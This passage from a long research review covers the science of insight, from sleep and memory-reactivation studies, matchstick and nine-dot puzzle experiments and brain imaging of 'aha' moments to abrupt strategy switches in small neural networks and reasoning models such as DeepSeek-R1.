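People who reached N2 had the lowest discovery rate in one experiment and the highest in the other. Löwe and colleagues found no significant advantage of N1 over staying awake. Their N2 group did better than the waking group (*p* = 0.038), but they had not predicted this, and the difference would not remain significant after a standard correction for comparing three groups. They do not know why the experiments disagree. The tasks differ in several ways. For example, the number rule is there from the start, whereas the colour rule appears only after people have learned to do the task without it.

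In both experiments, people who slept at all found the rule more often than people who stayed awake: 58% against 31% in the first and 76% against 56% in the second, although the second difference could easily be chance. But neither experiment assigned people to sleep, and those who doze off in a laboratory chair may differ from those who stay awake. People who find hidden rules may also be unusual from the start. In another of the experiments that Verleger and colleagues review, 6 of 26 people found the number rule, and their brain responses already differed from everyone else's in the first block. Lacaux and colleagues checked that their groups had performed equally well before the break. They also note that only 3 of the 16 early discoverers later reached N1 without going deeper, so people who reach only N1 don't seem to be better at the task in general. This makes the N1 result more credible,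 but it doesn't replace random assignment.

### Puzzles that sleep did not help solve

Experiments with more ordinary puzzles have mostly found that sleep is no better than the same time awake. In 2018, Svenja Brodt and colleagues gave 62 people riddles, anagrams and pairs of pictures in which they had to spot a change. People tried twice, either without a break or with a three-hour break spent awake or asleep. The break helped with the riddles, but sleeping through it did not help further. Schönauer, Brodt and colleagues (2018) also found no benefit from sleep in a study of 77 people, *Sleep Does Not Promote Solving Classical Insight Problems and Magic Tricks*. Hołda, Głodek and colleagues (2020) found no benefit from napping on more open-ended, realistic problems in *Ill-Defined Problem Solving Does Not Benefit From Daytime Napping*.

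There are exceptions. In *After Being Challenged by a Video Game Problem, Sleep Increases the Chance to Solve It*, 12 of 14 people who napped solved the problem, compared with 7 of 15 who stayed awake. Most of these experiments, whatever their results, were too small to rule out a modest effect.

One plausible explanation for the pattern is that people can find a hidden regularity using only evidence already in memory. Someone who practises the number task sees the mirror pattern 90 times before going to bed, and only has to notice what the trials have in common. The light-bulb puzzle also requires a fact that isn't in the puzzle, that bulbs get hot, which the solver has to recall from other experience. Scientific discovery includes both kinds of problem. Mendeleev, who reportedly saw the rule behind the periodic table in a dream, had been puzzling over data that contained it, so his case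 is more like the number task than like a proof that needs an idea from another field.

*Creative problem-solving after experimentally provoking dreams of unsolved puzzles during REM sleep* (Konkoly, Morris and colleagues, 2026) suggests another explanation. The unsuccessful experiments often gave people ten or more problems at once, which may have been too many to incubate in one night.

### Playing sounds to sleeping people

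Participants who slept differ in many ways from those who stayed awake, so comparing them is a weaker test than changing only what happens during sleep. In targeted memory reactivation, people learn something while hearing a particular sound, and the experimenter quietly plays the sound again while they sleep.

*Targeted Memory Reactivation During Sleep Improves Next-Day Problem Solving* (Sanders, Osburn and colleagues, 2019) applied this to unsolved puzzles. On each of two evenings, 57 people worked on puzzles for two minutes each until they had failed to solve six. A different sound clip looped during each puzzle. The participants practised which sound went with which puzzle, then slept at home wearing a device that played the sounds for three of the six puzzles when it detected slow-wave sleep. Neither they nor the experimenters knew which three. On the mornings after, participants solved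 31.7% of the cued puzzles (about 1.9 of six per person) and 20.5% of the others (about 1.2 of six).

This is the best evidence that processing during sleep can help to solve a puzzle. Each person served as their own comparison, so tiredness and talent cannot explain the difference, and the sounds contained no hints. However, the experiment was not preregistered and had no group that stayed awake. Sanders and colleagues also note that the sounds may have drawn processing away from the other three puzzles, in which case cueing would change which puzzles a person solves without raising the total. In another study, *Sleep Facilitates Problem Solving With No Additional Gain Through Targeted Memory Reactivation*, a night's sleep helped people with a video-game problem, but cues during slow-wave or REM sleep made no difference.

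Konkoly and colleagues used similar puzzles and sounds to influence dreams. They recruited 20 people, nearly all of whom often have lucid dreams, in which the dreamer knows that it is a dream. They asked the participants to keep working on a puzzle if they heard its sound in a dream, and to sniff to signal that they were doing so. During REM sleep, the experimenters played the sounds for half of each person's unsolved puzzles.

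The sounds made people dream about the cued puzzles more often. People solved 42% of the puzzles they had dreamed about, compared with 17% of the rest. But a person may dream more about a puzzle that they are already close to solving, so the fair comparison is between cued and uncued puzzles, because the experimenters chose at random which ones to cue. People solved 30% of the cued puzzles and 22% of the others, and the difference was not significant. A gain appeared among the 12 people whose dreams had followed the cues, but Konkoly and colleagues picked out this group after seeing the data.

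Deliberate effort within the dream did not seem to help. People solved only 1 of the 9 puzzles they had dreamed about lucidly, compared with 6 of the 13 that appeared in ordinary dreams. One lucid dreamer asked a dream version of the experimenter for the answer, but she said she didn't know it.

Cues can also steer the brief dreams that come as people fall asleep. In *Targeted dream incubation at sleep onset increases post-sleep creative performance*, Haar Horowitz, Esfahany and colleagues (2023) prompted people to dream about trees. These people later did better on creative tasks about trees than people who had napped without the prompt or had thought about trees while awake. Such tasks reward producing many original ideas, and waking breaks also help more with that than with finding a single answer. Lacaux and colleagues found no sign that dreamlike images at sleep onset helped people discover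 the number rule, even when the images were about the task.

### What sleep might do to memories

The best-known proposal for how sleep might aid insight is *replay*. Cells in a rat's hippocampus, a brain region essential for forming new memories, fire in a certain pattern as the rat learns a maze and in similar patterns when it sleeps. According to an influential theory, the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and later passes them to the cortex, which changes slowly and so doesn't overwrite existing knowledge. Replay could aid insight by bringing together experiences that happened separately.

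The cell recordings come mainly from animals. In people, brain scans have shown that hippocampal areas active during route learning become active again in sleep, and more reactivation was associated with better memory of the route. Sanders and colleagues tested whether reactivation cues help people solve puzzles, but they inferred replay from the result rather than recording it. Löwe and colleagues point out that if replay puts the answer together overnight, people should know it when they wake up. But mostly they don't. In the 2021 nap experiment, people found the rule about 94 trials after the break on average, and in Sanders and colleagues' experiment, people solved the puzzles at an even rate throughout the four minutes they had in the morning. Sleep seems to make a later discovery more likely without providing the answer.

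*Extraction of shared structure* would fit that better. If the brain replays many similar experiences, each replay strengthens what they have in common, while the details that differ fade. The mirror pattern in the number task is such a common element. *REM refines and rescues memory representations* reports some human evidence from cueing. Playing sounds linked to faces during REM sleep made people better at recognising those faces but also more likely to "recognise" new ones. That looks like learning a general type at the expense of the individual cases.

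*REM sleep favors the restructuring of problem-related semantic associations* (Bieth, Decat and colleagues, 2026) measured restructuring separately from solving. Participants were given a riddle that asks how Zoe can throw a stone that lands in the sky. (She is playing hopscotch, and in France the last part of the court is called the sky.) Before and after a 90-minute nap or a waking break, they rated how closely 20 relevant words were related to one another. After naps with REM sleep, people rated distantly related words as more closely related than before, compared with the waking group. The riddle was solved by 5 of 44 people after naps with REM sleep, 1 of 20 after naps without it and 4 of 20 after staying awake. The representation changed as the theory predicts, but there was no sign of more solutions, although so few people solved the riddle that the experiment could have missed a benefit.

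*Weakening of connections* is the most speculative of the three proposals. According to the synaptic homeostasis hypothesis, connections between brain cells grow stronger during the day and sleep scales them back, removing many weak ones. Löwe and colleagues suggest that this could leave a person less tied to the old strategy and readier to notice a better one. The proposal resembles the forgetting explanation for why waking breaks help, and it would explain why people need more practice after waking before they find the rule.

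The idea rests partly on the group's earlier work with artificial neural networks. The human evidence comes from electrical brain recordings, in which power falls off from slow to fast rhythms. A steeper fall predicted discovery of the colour rule better than the sleep stages did, and some models link a steeper fall to a shift in the balance between excitation and inhibition. But the fall also steepens as sleep deepens, whatever the cause, and it is still unclear whether connections weaken at all during the kind of sleep in these naps.

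## Matchsticks, word problems and hidden pictures: evidence for restructuring

A nap changed how people related the words in the hopscotch riddle, but it did not help more of them solve it. So restructuring might cause the solution, or it might only happen around the same time. To find out, an experimenter needs puzzles for which she can name the unhelpful representation in advance. She can then predict which puzzles people will find hard and what will make them easier. Matchstick puzzles suit this purpose well.

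### Three ways to change a representation

Someone who solves a puzzle without new information already had the knowledge they needed, so it is odd that they got stuck. The psychologist Stellan Ohlsson developed representational change theory from the 1980s onwards to explain this. In his account, past experience shapes how a person first represents a problem. That representation brings only some of their knowledge to mind, which limits the solutions they consider. If none of those solutions works, the person reaches an impasse, and searching harder among them will not help. A new representation brings different knowledge to mind. If the solution is then only a step or two away, the person finds it quickly, and it seems to come from nowhere.

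Ohlsson and his colleagues described three processes that change a representation. *Re-encoding* reinterprets part of the problem, as when someone stops reading "sky" in the riddle as the air overhead. *Constraint relaxation* drops a requirement that the problem never imposed. For example, people who are locked out usually look for a key because they assume the door must stay intact, but in an emergency they could look for an axe. *Chunk decomposition* breaks a familiar pattern into its parts. A practised reader sees the numeral X as a single symbol and must make an effort to see two crossed lines.

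According to the theory, these changes are the mind's involuntary response to repeated failure, and small changes come before large ones. A constraint that affects only one number in an equation is easier to give up than one that affects the form of the whole equation. A "loose" chunk such as VII, whose parts V, I and I are themselves numerals, is easier to break up than a "tight" one such as X, whose slanted lines mean nothing separately.

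### Two matchstick problems

In *Constraint Relaxation and Chunk Decomposition in Insight Problem Solving*, Knoblich, Ohlsson and colleagues (1999) tested these predictions with false equations in Roman numerals made of matchsticks. The solver has to make each equation true by moving one stick, without throwing any away.

One of the problems is XI = III + III, or 11 = 3 + 3. Most people start by moving upright sticks from one numeral to another, but no such move works. The solution is to slide one of the slanted sticks in the X to make a V, which gives VI = III + III. The solver has to decompose the X, which is a tight chunk, but the result is an ordinary sum.

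The problem III = III + III is hard for a different reason. The sticks in the numerals are easy to see as separate, but moving them doesn't help. The solver has to turn the upright stick of the plus sign flat to make a second equals sign, giving III = III = III. This equation is true but strange to write, because people learn at school that an equation states the result of a calculation. The solver has to relax two constraints, that the signs stay fixed and that one side contains a sum.

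In the first experiment, 20 students in Hamburg had up to five minutes for each problem and later tried a second set of problems of the same types. The table gives an example of each type and the median solution times, with failures counted as 300 seconds.

| Problem | Solution | Main obstacle | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VI = VII + I | VII = VI + I | Numbers normally stay fixed | 40 s | 33 s |
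| I = II + II | I = III − II | Numbers and signs normally stay fixed | 155 s | 38 s |
| III = III + III | III = III = III | Signs normally stay fixed, and equations contain a sum | 300 s | 10 s |
| XI = III + III | VI = III + III | X looks like a single unit | 140 s | 42 s |

As the theory predicted, the first three types got harder in that order, and the X problem was harder than the first type. At least half of the students ran out of time on III = III + III. In another experiment, with 78 students in Chicago, 96% solved the first type and 90% solved the second, but at least half failed each of the other two.

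The difficulty largely disappeared on the second set of problems. Knoblich and colleagues take this to mean that a constraint stays relaxed once someone has relaxed it. How similar the two sets looked made little difference. The Chicago students solved 96% of the second set when it repeated the same problems and 95% when both the numbers and their order were new. However, the experimenters had told students the answer to every problem they failed, so the quick second solutions show that a new representation carries over well to similar problems, but not how people first find it.

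The third experiment gives the best evidence that the two obstacles are different. Some students began with equations that already had two equals signs, such as VI = III = III, which has to become VI = III + III. All 16 solved this type, compared with 11 of the 18 students who began with the ordinary version. Showing students two equals signs from the start removed that obstacle, but it made almost no difference on problems that require taking an X apart, where 11 of 16 students solved XI = VI = VI and 11 of 18 solved the ordinary version.

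Forgetting during a break and chance cues may help people restructure a problem, but neither is necessary. Knoblich and colleagues point out that their students often escaped an impasse within five minutes, with no break and nothing new on the screen. If the students had been stuck because each failed attempt strengthened the wrong idea, they should have needed a break to let that idea fade.

### Search that monitors its own progress

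Other psychologists doubt that insight needs a special explanation. Robert Weisberg has argued that people create by gradually transforming what they already know, using ordinary thinking. James MacGregor, Thomas Ormerod and Edward Chronicle proposed a more precise alternative in 2001. In their account, people search for moves that seem to bring them closer to the goal and look for a different kind of move only when they can no longer make enough progress.

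Their main example was the nine-dot problem, in which the solver has to draw four straight lines through all the dots in a three-by-three square without lifting the pen or retracing a line. *Conceptual recoding of new ideas during and after solution* (Ormerod, MacGregor and colleagues, 2022) reports that fewer than 5% of people usually succeed in ten minutes. In one solution, the first line starts at the bottom left dot and runs up the left side to one space past the top dot. The second runs diagonally down through two dots to a point one space to the right of the bottom row. The third returns along the bottom row to the start, and the fourth goes diagonally through the centre to the top right dot.

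The traditional explanation is that people see a square and don't think of drawing outside it. Weisberg and Joseph Alba tested this in 1981 by telling people they could. They then drew lines outside the square, but many still failed to solve the problem.

The progress-monitoring account explains the difficulty without assuming that solvers hold a false belief about the square. At each step, solvers divide the number of dots left by the number of lines left and look for a line that cancels at least that many. They start with nine dots and four lines, so the target for the first line is 2.25 dots. A line across the top cancels three, leaving six dots for three lines. A line down the right side and another along the bottom cancel two each, which exactly meets the target both times. The solver then finds that the last line can't reach both remaining dots. Because the first three lines all met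 their targets, the solver had little reason to give up the approach earlier.

This predicts that people should look for unusual moves sooner if they have to cancel the dots with *three* lines instead of the usual four. Each line must then cancel three dots. The first can do so, but a second line that stays within the square can cancel only two more, so solvers run into trouble sooner. Ormerod and colleagues found that 24 of 69 people (35%) solved the three-line version, compared with 9 of 67 (12%) who solved the usual one. The three-line solution also requires lines that go outside the square and turn at very sharp angles, which works because the dots are wide enough for a slightly slanted line to pass through a whole row. If reluctance to leave the square were the main obstacle, the three-line version should have been at least as hard. A possible reply is that the number three encourages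 people to see three rows instead of a square, which would itself be a change of representation.

In another set of experiments, led by Ormerod, people solved an insight problem less often when moves that seemed to make progress were available, which the account also predicts.

Defenders of representational change have two replies to Weisberg and Alba. The first is that the instruction addressed the wrong constraint. Kershaw and Ohlsson, in *Training for Insight*, suggest that people don't mind going outside the figure but resist turning where there is no dot and crossing their own lines. They gave 30 people exercises that required both. Nineteen of them (63%) then solved a variant of the nine-dot problem, compared with 11 of 30 (37%) without training. Exercises meant to strengthen the constraints did not make people significantly worse at the problem.

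The second reply is that relaxing a constraint creates a new difficulty. Once lines can end anywhere on the paper, the solver has many more of them to search through. Öllinger, Jones and Knoblich (2014), in *The dynamics of search, impasse, and representational change*, gave people increasingly specific hints, up to showing them the points outside the square where the lines turn. With the hints, people changed their representation sooner and solved the problem more often. In the researchers' model, which combines both theories, people search by ordinary rules of thumb, and a change of representation alters what they search through.

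Matchstick problems allow a more direct comparison because an experimenter can vary the constraint and the apparent progress separately. In *The complementary roles of knowledge and strategy in insight problem-solving*, Ormerod and MacGregor (2020) gave 133 people problems that either required an equation with two equals signs or already had that form. They also varied the size of the numbers. When one numeral is much larger than the others, it is clearly the main reason the two sides don't match, so people should focus on it.

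Only 4 of 32 people (12%) solved the small-number problem that required the unusual form, while 21 of 34 (62%) solved the large-number one. More than 70% solved the problems that already had the unusual form, whatever the size of the numbers. So the constraint made the problem hard, as Ohlsson's theory predicts, but a clue about where to make progress largely overcame it. However, each condition used only one problem, so something else about the large-number problem may have made it easier. When Öllinger, Jones and Knoblich used matchstick problems that take two moves, the change of representation strongly affected how many people succeeded, while search heuristics had little effect.

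The two theories are largely compatible because each is strongest where the other is weak. Representational change theory explains well why III = III + III is harder than VI = VII + I, but progress monitoring does not. Progress monitoring gives a specific reason why people give up one approach and look for another. Neither theory originally explained where the new idea comes from, as Ormerod and colleagues admit about both their own theory and Ohlsson's.

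They now suggest that people get new ideas by comparing their failed attempts. For example, a person may notice that two attempts at the nine-dot problem differ in the length of a line and the angle at which it turns. She then starts to see that she can vary both, and eventually tries a line that goes past the last dot. In support of this, people did much better on the four-line version after working on the three-line one (42% instead of 12%), while working on the four-line version first didn't help with the three-line one. But everyone had seen the solution to the first problem half an hour earlier, so they may have learned from that instead of from their own failures.

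### Do people feel the answer coming?

If people solve insight problems by steady search, they might feel themselves getting closer to the answer. In *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987) asked people to mark how "warm" they felt every 15 seconds as they worked, on a three-centimetre line from cold to hot. In the main experiment, students tried insight puzzles and school algebra problems. Their ratings rose gradually in the last minute before they solved an algebra problem, but on insight puzzles the ratings rose little until the answer came.

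The difference was only a tendency. Metcalfe and Wiebe ranked each person's solved problems by how much warmth had increased and correlated the ranking with problem type. A correlation of 1 would mean that warmth increased more on every algebra problem than on any insight puzzle. The average was 0.35 by one measure and 0.32 by another. For a typical person, this means warmth increased more on the algebra problem in about two of every three pairings of a solved algebra problem with a solved insight puzzle, leaving out ties.

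The students were also poor at predicting which insight puzzles they would solve. Beforehand, they ranked the problems by how likely they thought they were to succeed. The rankings predicted success moderately well on algebra (average correlation 0.40) but not on insight puzzles (0.08, indistinguishable from zero). In an earlier experiment of Metcalfe's, warmth increased more gradually when people were about to give a wrong answer, so a feeling of steady progress on an insight puzzle may be a sign that the answer will be wrong.

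Metcalfe and Wiebe deliberately chose puzzles that needed little work apart from the key idea. These puzzles have few intermediate steps that could make anyone feel warmer, so a sudden jump in warmth ratings could reflect how short the puzzles are rather than a special way of thinking. In a later experiment with filmed magic tricks, people reported which tricks they had worked out by insight, and their warmth ratings did not differ between those tricks and the others. The ratings also cover only what people notice. *Neural Activity When People Solve Verbal Problems with Insight* (Jung-Beeman, Bowden and colleagues, 2004) describes experiments in which people who had not yet solved a word problem read its answer faster than an unrelated word. The answer was already partly active in memory before they were aware of it.

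### How often an aha is right

Solutions that come with an aha experience are correct more often than those that don't. Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen (2018) report that at least six studies have found this basic result, and that a stronger feeling also predicts a more accurate answer. They compare the feeling to a chess expert's intuition about a good move. People may not be able to see how they reached an idea but still have useful information about how good it is. The feeling would then be the kind of filter Poincaré described.

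A strong feeling of insight is only weak evidence that an answer is right. In *Insight predicts subsequent memory via cortical representational change and hippocampal activity* (Becker, Sommer and Cabeza, 2025), people identified objects in pictures that are hard to make out. They reported strong insight for 65.3% of their correct answers and 40.5% of their wrong ones. At those rates, strong insight multiplies the odds that an answer is right by about 1.6. That would not help much in research, where most new ideas fail, because it would raise an idea's chance of being right from 10% to only about 15%. The true figure for scientists may be quite different, since nobody has collected similar data on their ideas.

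Experimenters can also create false insights. Hilary Grimmer and her co-workers had people study lists of related words and then solve anagrams. Some anagrams looked like a word that the lists had brought to mind but spelled something else. People often gave the suggested word and felt they had had an insight. The feeling probably came from how easily the word came to mind. That ease is usually a fair guide to a good answer, but experimenters can easily exploit it, so an aha is poor evidence that someone has restructured a problem.

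### Brain activity during word problems

Brain recordings might show whether insight involves a different process, without relying entirely on what people feel. Functional MRI locates changes in activity to within a few millimetres, but it measures blood oxygen, which responds over several seconds. EEG records electrical signals from the scalp with much better timing but locates their source only roughly. Jung-Beeman and colleagues used both, with different people in each experiment.

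The problems were remote associates, such as *pine*, *crab* and *sauce*, for which the answer is *apple*. People pressed a button when they had a solution, said it aloud, and then reported whether it had come with insight, so insight solutions could be compared with other solutions to the same kind of problem. They reported insight for 56% of their solutions in both experiments, and these solutions took about as long as the rest.

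In the MRI experiment, a region near the front of the right temporal lobe was more active during solutions with insight than during those without it in 12 of the 13 people analyzed. The difference was at most about 0.3% of the signal. The EEG experiment, with 19 people, found a burst of fast gamma activity over the same part of the head, starting about 0.3 seconds before they pressed the button. Slower alpha activity had increased over the back of the right side about a second earlier, which Jung-Beeman and colleagues had not predicted. They suggest that the brain was briefly reducing visual input, which would allow a weak idea to gain strength.

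They explain the temporal activity by proposing that the right hemisphere responds to each word with a broad, weak set of associations, while the left responds with a few strong ones. Broad sets overlap more, so they are more likely to share a distant connection such as *apple*. This is plausible, but the gamma burst does not show the connection being made. The researchers conclude that the burst probably came at about the moment people became aware of the answer, since they needed a fraction of a second to press the button, and whatever produced the answer may have happened earlier.

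Later findings conflict about the region. *Ultra‐high‐field fMRI insights on insight* reports that stronger insight came with more activity in the *left* anterior temporal lobe. Electrical stimulation should be a better test, because it can show whether activity in the region causes insight or only accompanies it. Two experiments applied a weak current over the right anterior temporal lobe. *TDCS to the right anterior temporal lobe facilitates insight problem-solving* reports that this helped people solve word problems, but *Anodal transcranial direct current stimulation of the right anterior temporal lobe* reports no significant effect. The region may well contribute to insight on verbal problems, but the evidence that it causes insight is weak.

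### Measuring a changed representation

Becker and colleagues tried to measure the change of representation itself. They showed 31 people 120 Mooney images, which are photographs of ordinary objects reduced to patches of pure black and white. Most look like meaningless blobs at first. Then the viewer may suddenly see a dog or a snail, and the same patches now look like its ears or its shell.

Each image stayed on the screen in the scanner for ten seconds, and people pressed a button when they recognised the object. They then rated from 1 to 4 how sudden the solution had been, how positive they felt and how certain they were. The sum of the three ratings was their insight score. They couldn't type in the scanner, so they reported what they had seen by picking one of four categories, such as "mammal".

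The first measure of change compared two patterns of activity across many small volumes of brain tissue, one from half a second after the image appeared and one from the moment of the button press. If *r* is the correlation between the two patterns, then

change = 1 − *r*,

so a larger value means that the brain was responding more differently to the same image. In two of the six visual regions tested, the patterns changed more when people reported stronger insight. One was in the lateral occipital cortex and the other in the fusiform gyrus, and both help people recognise objects.

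A pattern can change for many reasons, so the second measure tested whether it came to represent the right object. If a brain region represents an image as a dog, its activity should be more like its activity for other animals than for a tombstone. For each image, the researchers calculated how similar its pattern was to the patterns for the others. They compared this profile with the similarities between the objects according to two artificial neural networks, AlexNet (trained on photographs) and Word2Vec (trained on text). With stronger insight, the brain's profile moved further towards the networks' profile between the first moment and the solution, for both networks and in both regions.

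The effects were small. A one-standard-deviation increase in insight went with an increase of 0.01 to 0.02 standard deviations in the first measure and about 0.06 in the second. The link was stronger in the amygdala (0.18), which is involved in emotion, and in the front part of the hippocampus (0.13). Activity in both regions depended mainly on how certain people felt. The visual regions, amygdala and hippocampus also worked more closely together when insight was strong.

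About five days later, people took a memory test at home. They had to recognise the image, remember that they had solved it, and name the object. The odds of doing all three were about twice as high for images solved with strong insight as for those solved with weak insight. Memory was also better when the pattern in the visual regions had changed more, and this link grew stronger as insight increased. The front of the hippocampus showed a similar interaction, but the amygdala did not. Becker and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus responds to the surprise when blobs turn into an object and stores the event more firmly as a result. The second measure gave less consistent support, because its link with memory depended on insight with Word2Vec but not with AlexNet.

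This is the closest any of these experiments has come to observing a representation change in the brain. The main difficulty is that the insight score includes certainty. People who see a dog clearly will be more certain of it than people who can barely make one out, and their visual cortex will probably represent a dog more strongly. The results could therefore reflect how well people recognised the object, even if everyone recognised it in the same way. Speed is another problem. Strong insights took a median of 2.7 seconds and weak ones 5.1, and the MRI signal changes so slowly that responses to moments less than three seconds apart overlap heavily. The researchers adjusted for solution time, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

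The data are also correlational. Becker and colleagues note that the visual change could trigger the response in the hippocampus and amygdala, or those regions could help cause the change. For example, a vague memory of a cat might guide the visual system towards seeing one.

Recognising a dog is also much easier than devising a theory. The viewer already knows what dogs look like, the image contains enough information to identify one, and recognition takes seconds. A scientist may have to build the new representation over months, with no guarantee that there is anything to find. People who reported more insight with the pictures also reported more with anagrams, but this may only mean that some people give higher ratings on any task.

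Even a perfect map of the brain regions involved would not settle the argument between Ohlsson and his rivals. Both theories predict that a stuck person will eventually consider different possibilities, and a burst of activity in the temporal lobe fits either one. To choose between them, researchers would need to know what the brain computes at that moment, including what makes it give up the old approach and how it selects the new one. The progress-monitoring account describes what makes people give up an approach, and it is specific enough that researchers have programmed a model that solves the nine-dot problem. How people select a good new representation is much harder to specify, and outside a small puzzle the possibilities may be unlimited.

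## Sudden changes of approach in neural networks and reasoning models

Researchers can record every number in an artificial neural network's computation before, during and after a sudden change, which they can't do with a brain. Sudden changes can happen during training, when an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's weights and performance sometimes jumps. They can also happen during a language model's single attempt at a problem. The weights then stay fixed and only the text in the model's context grows, so a change of approach has to come from that text and from chance in choosing the next words.

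An automated alignment researcher works by reasoning with fixed weights, so a sudden jump during training could happen only in the small model it trains.

### Abrupt switches during training

The best-known jump during training is delayed generalisation, or "grokking". For example, a small network learning a kind of arithmetic may soon get all its training examples right while doing badly on examples it has not seen. Much later, after a long period with no apparent progress, its accuracy on unseen examples rises steeply. This only loosely resembles an impasse followed by insight, because the weights keep changing throughout the flat period, and the test score can jump even if the underlying learning is gradual.

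The choice of measure can also make a gradual process look sudden. In *TACIT*, Medeiros (2026) trained a small model to turn a picture of a maze into the same picture with the route marked in red. The route stays invisible for 68% of the process and then appears everywhere at once within 2% of it, which Medeiros compares to a "eureka" moment. But the training method teaches the model to blend steadily from one picture to the other, so the route may redden gradually until it is strong enough to count as visible.

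Löwe, Touzo and colleagues (2023), in *Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks*, made a closer comparison with people. They gave 99 people and 99 tiny networks a version of the moving-dots task from the nap experiment, in which colour starts to predict the correct key without any announcement. Each network had one input for motion (*x*ₘ) and one for colour (*x*꜀). It multiplied each input by a weight *w* and a gate *g*, and chose a key according to whether this sum was positive or negative:

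*g*ₘ*w*ₘ*x*ₘ + *g*꜀*w*꜀*x*꜀ + noise.

After every trial, the training algorithm adjusted the weights and gates slightly to reduce the error, adding some random noise each time. A penalty called L1 regularisation also pushed both gates towards zero with constant force. While colour was useless, nothing opposed the penalty, so the colour gate stayed almost shut. The colour weight had no penalty, and noise could make it drift to a large value without affecting the network's choices.

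Once colour became useful, training pushed the colour gate open with a force equal to colour input × colour weight × error, where an output of zero counts as an error of 1. The penalty pushed back with a force of 0.07. The colour input averaged 0.22, and the colour weight averaged 1.2 in networks that later switched abruptly and 0.4 in the rest. At those values, the gate starts to open when the error exceeds 0.07 / (0.22 × 1.2) = 0.27 in the first group and 0.80 in the second. As the gate opens, the colour weight grows faster, which in turn opens the gate faster. This feedback makes the switch abrupt.

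Forty-nine of the 99 people and 46 of the 99 networks switched to using colour more steeply than any member of a control group for which colour never became useful. These switches came after an average of 130 trials in people and 175 in networks. No network switched abruptly without noise in the adjustments, and all of them did with enough noise. When Löwe and colleagues gave new networks the larger starting weights, the share that switched abruptly rose from 46% to 71%. They call the large colour weights "silent knowledge", but colour predicted nothing while those weights were forming, so "a lucky starting point" might be a better description.

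The close match in numbers is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers fitted each network's accuracy on motion to one person's and chose the learning rate to match people's average speed. They also found that the number of switches depends on the noise and the penalty, which they set themselves. The experiment does show that abrupt, delayed switches can occur in only some learners without a special insight mechanism. It doesn't explain how anyone finds a new representation, because colour was one of the network's two inputs from the start.

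### DeepSeek-R1's "aha moment"

A reasoning model writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described one such model, R1-Zero, which it had trained by reinforcement learning. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) explains that the training rewarded correct answers and the right format, without human examples of reasoning. DeepSeek reported an "aha moment" during training, when the model began to reconsider what it had already written. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), phrases such as "wait" or "alternatively" often mark this behaviour.

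DeepSeek's claim combines both kinds of change. The habit of reconsidering developed as the weights changed, but each use of it happens within one attempt, with the weights fixed. The appearance of the habit doesn't show that the model solves problems by restructuring them. The model's use of "wait" is also weak evidence, since people often write it in the kind of text that language models learn from. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company first trained the later model, R1, on thousands of examples of a conversational, human-like thinking process, so R1 may partly be imitating that style.

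### A million reasoning traces

D'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) ran the largest test of the claim in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen using DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning method. The tasks were cryptic crosswords, mathematics and Rush Hour, a puzzle about freeing a car from a crowded grid. They saved a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, every 50 training steps, and each checkpoint attempted every test problem eight times at each of four randomness settings. They also tested two larger models, Qwen with 7 billion parameters and Llama with 8 billion, on mathematics only. Together, the three models produced more than a million traces.

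A trace counted as containing a shift only if it had both a phrase such as "wait" and a real revision of the plan. GPT-4o judged whether the plan had really been revised. It agreed with the majority of human annotators on 18 of 20 traces, although pairs of annotators agreed only about 70% of the time.

An "aha" event is a stricter category, defined for one problem at one checkpoint. It has three conditions:

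1. *Prior failure*: at every earlier checkpoint, the share of correct attempts was below a threshold.
2. *Prior stability*: at every earlier checkpoint, the share of attempts with a shift was below a threshold.
3. *Performance gain*: at this checkpoint, attempts with a shift are correct more often than attempts overall, by more than a set margin.

The default value for all three is 0.125, or one in eight. Suppose a model fails a geometry problem in all eight attempts at each of its first three checkpoints and never shifts. At the fourth, it shifts in four attempts and gets all of them right, along with one of the other four. The first two conditions hold, because 0/8 is below 1/8. For the third, accuracy is 4/4 with a shift and 5/8 overall, a gain of 0.375, so this is an aha event. A single correct answer at an earlier checkpoint would have ruled this out as an aha event, since 1/8 is not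 below 1/8. If two of the four shifted attempts and two of the other four had been right, the gain would have been 2/4 − 4/8 = 0, because the shifted attempts would have been no more accurate than the others.

With so few attempts, luck can easily produce a gain, so the procedure also includes a statistical test. Even a real gain would not prove that the shift caused the success.

Shifts occurred in 6.31% of all traces, and only 1.79% of the small Qwen model's samples met the definition of an aha event. The results for shifts were:

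| Model and task | Traces with a shift | Correct without a shift | Correct with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B, mathematics | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen 1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 7B, mathematics | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 8B, mathematics | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |

About 70% of the shifts came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved, with or without a shift. The gap in the paper's pooled results for the small model (2.57% correct with a shift, 16.44% without) therefore mostly reflects the difficulty of that puzzle. The mathematics results are more informative. After adjusting for the problem, all three models were 5 to 8 percentage points less accurate when they shifted. On crosswords, the advantage of shifting was not significant after the same adjustment. Shifts did not become more helpful as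 training went on.

Shifting may not be what makes the answers worse, since a model is probably more likely to shift when an attempt is already going badly, just as people who see a doctor are on average less healthy than people who don't. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro describe the shifts as symptoms of unstable reasoning. Their data are good evidence that shifting rarely fixes a failing attempt in these models, but weaker evidence that the models would do better if they never shifted.

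### Prompting a model to reconsider

Prompting the small Qwen model to reconsider worked better than waiting for it to do so on its own. Running each problem a second time with an added sentence beginning "Wait, we need to reconsider" raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, from 32.2% to 40.6%. The prompt turned 50,574 wrong answers into right ones and 23,500 right answers into wrong ones.

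That gain covers all the attempts. The researchers also tested whether it depended on the model's uncertainty, measured by how evenly the model spread its probability over possible next words. In a larger set of 464,000 attempts, instead of 320,000, the gain was 15.4 points for the most uncertain fifth and 5.8 for the rest. Only 20% of the uncertain attempts were right at first, so they also had more errors to correct. The prompt's effect also varied by model, raising accuracy by 6 points for the larger Qwen model and lowering it by 4 for Llama.

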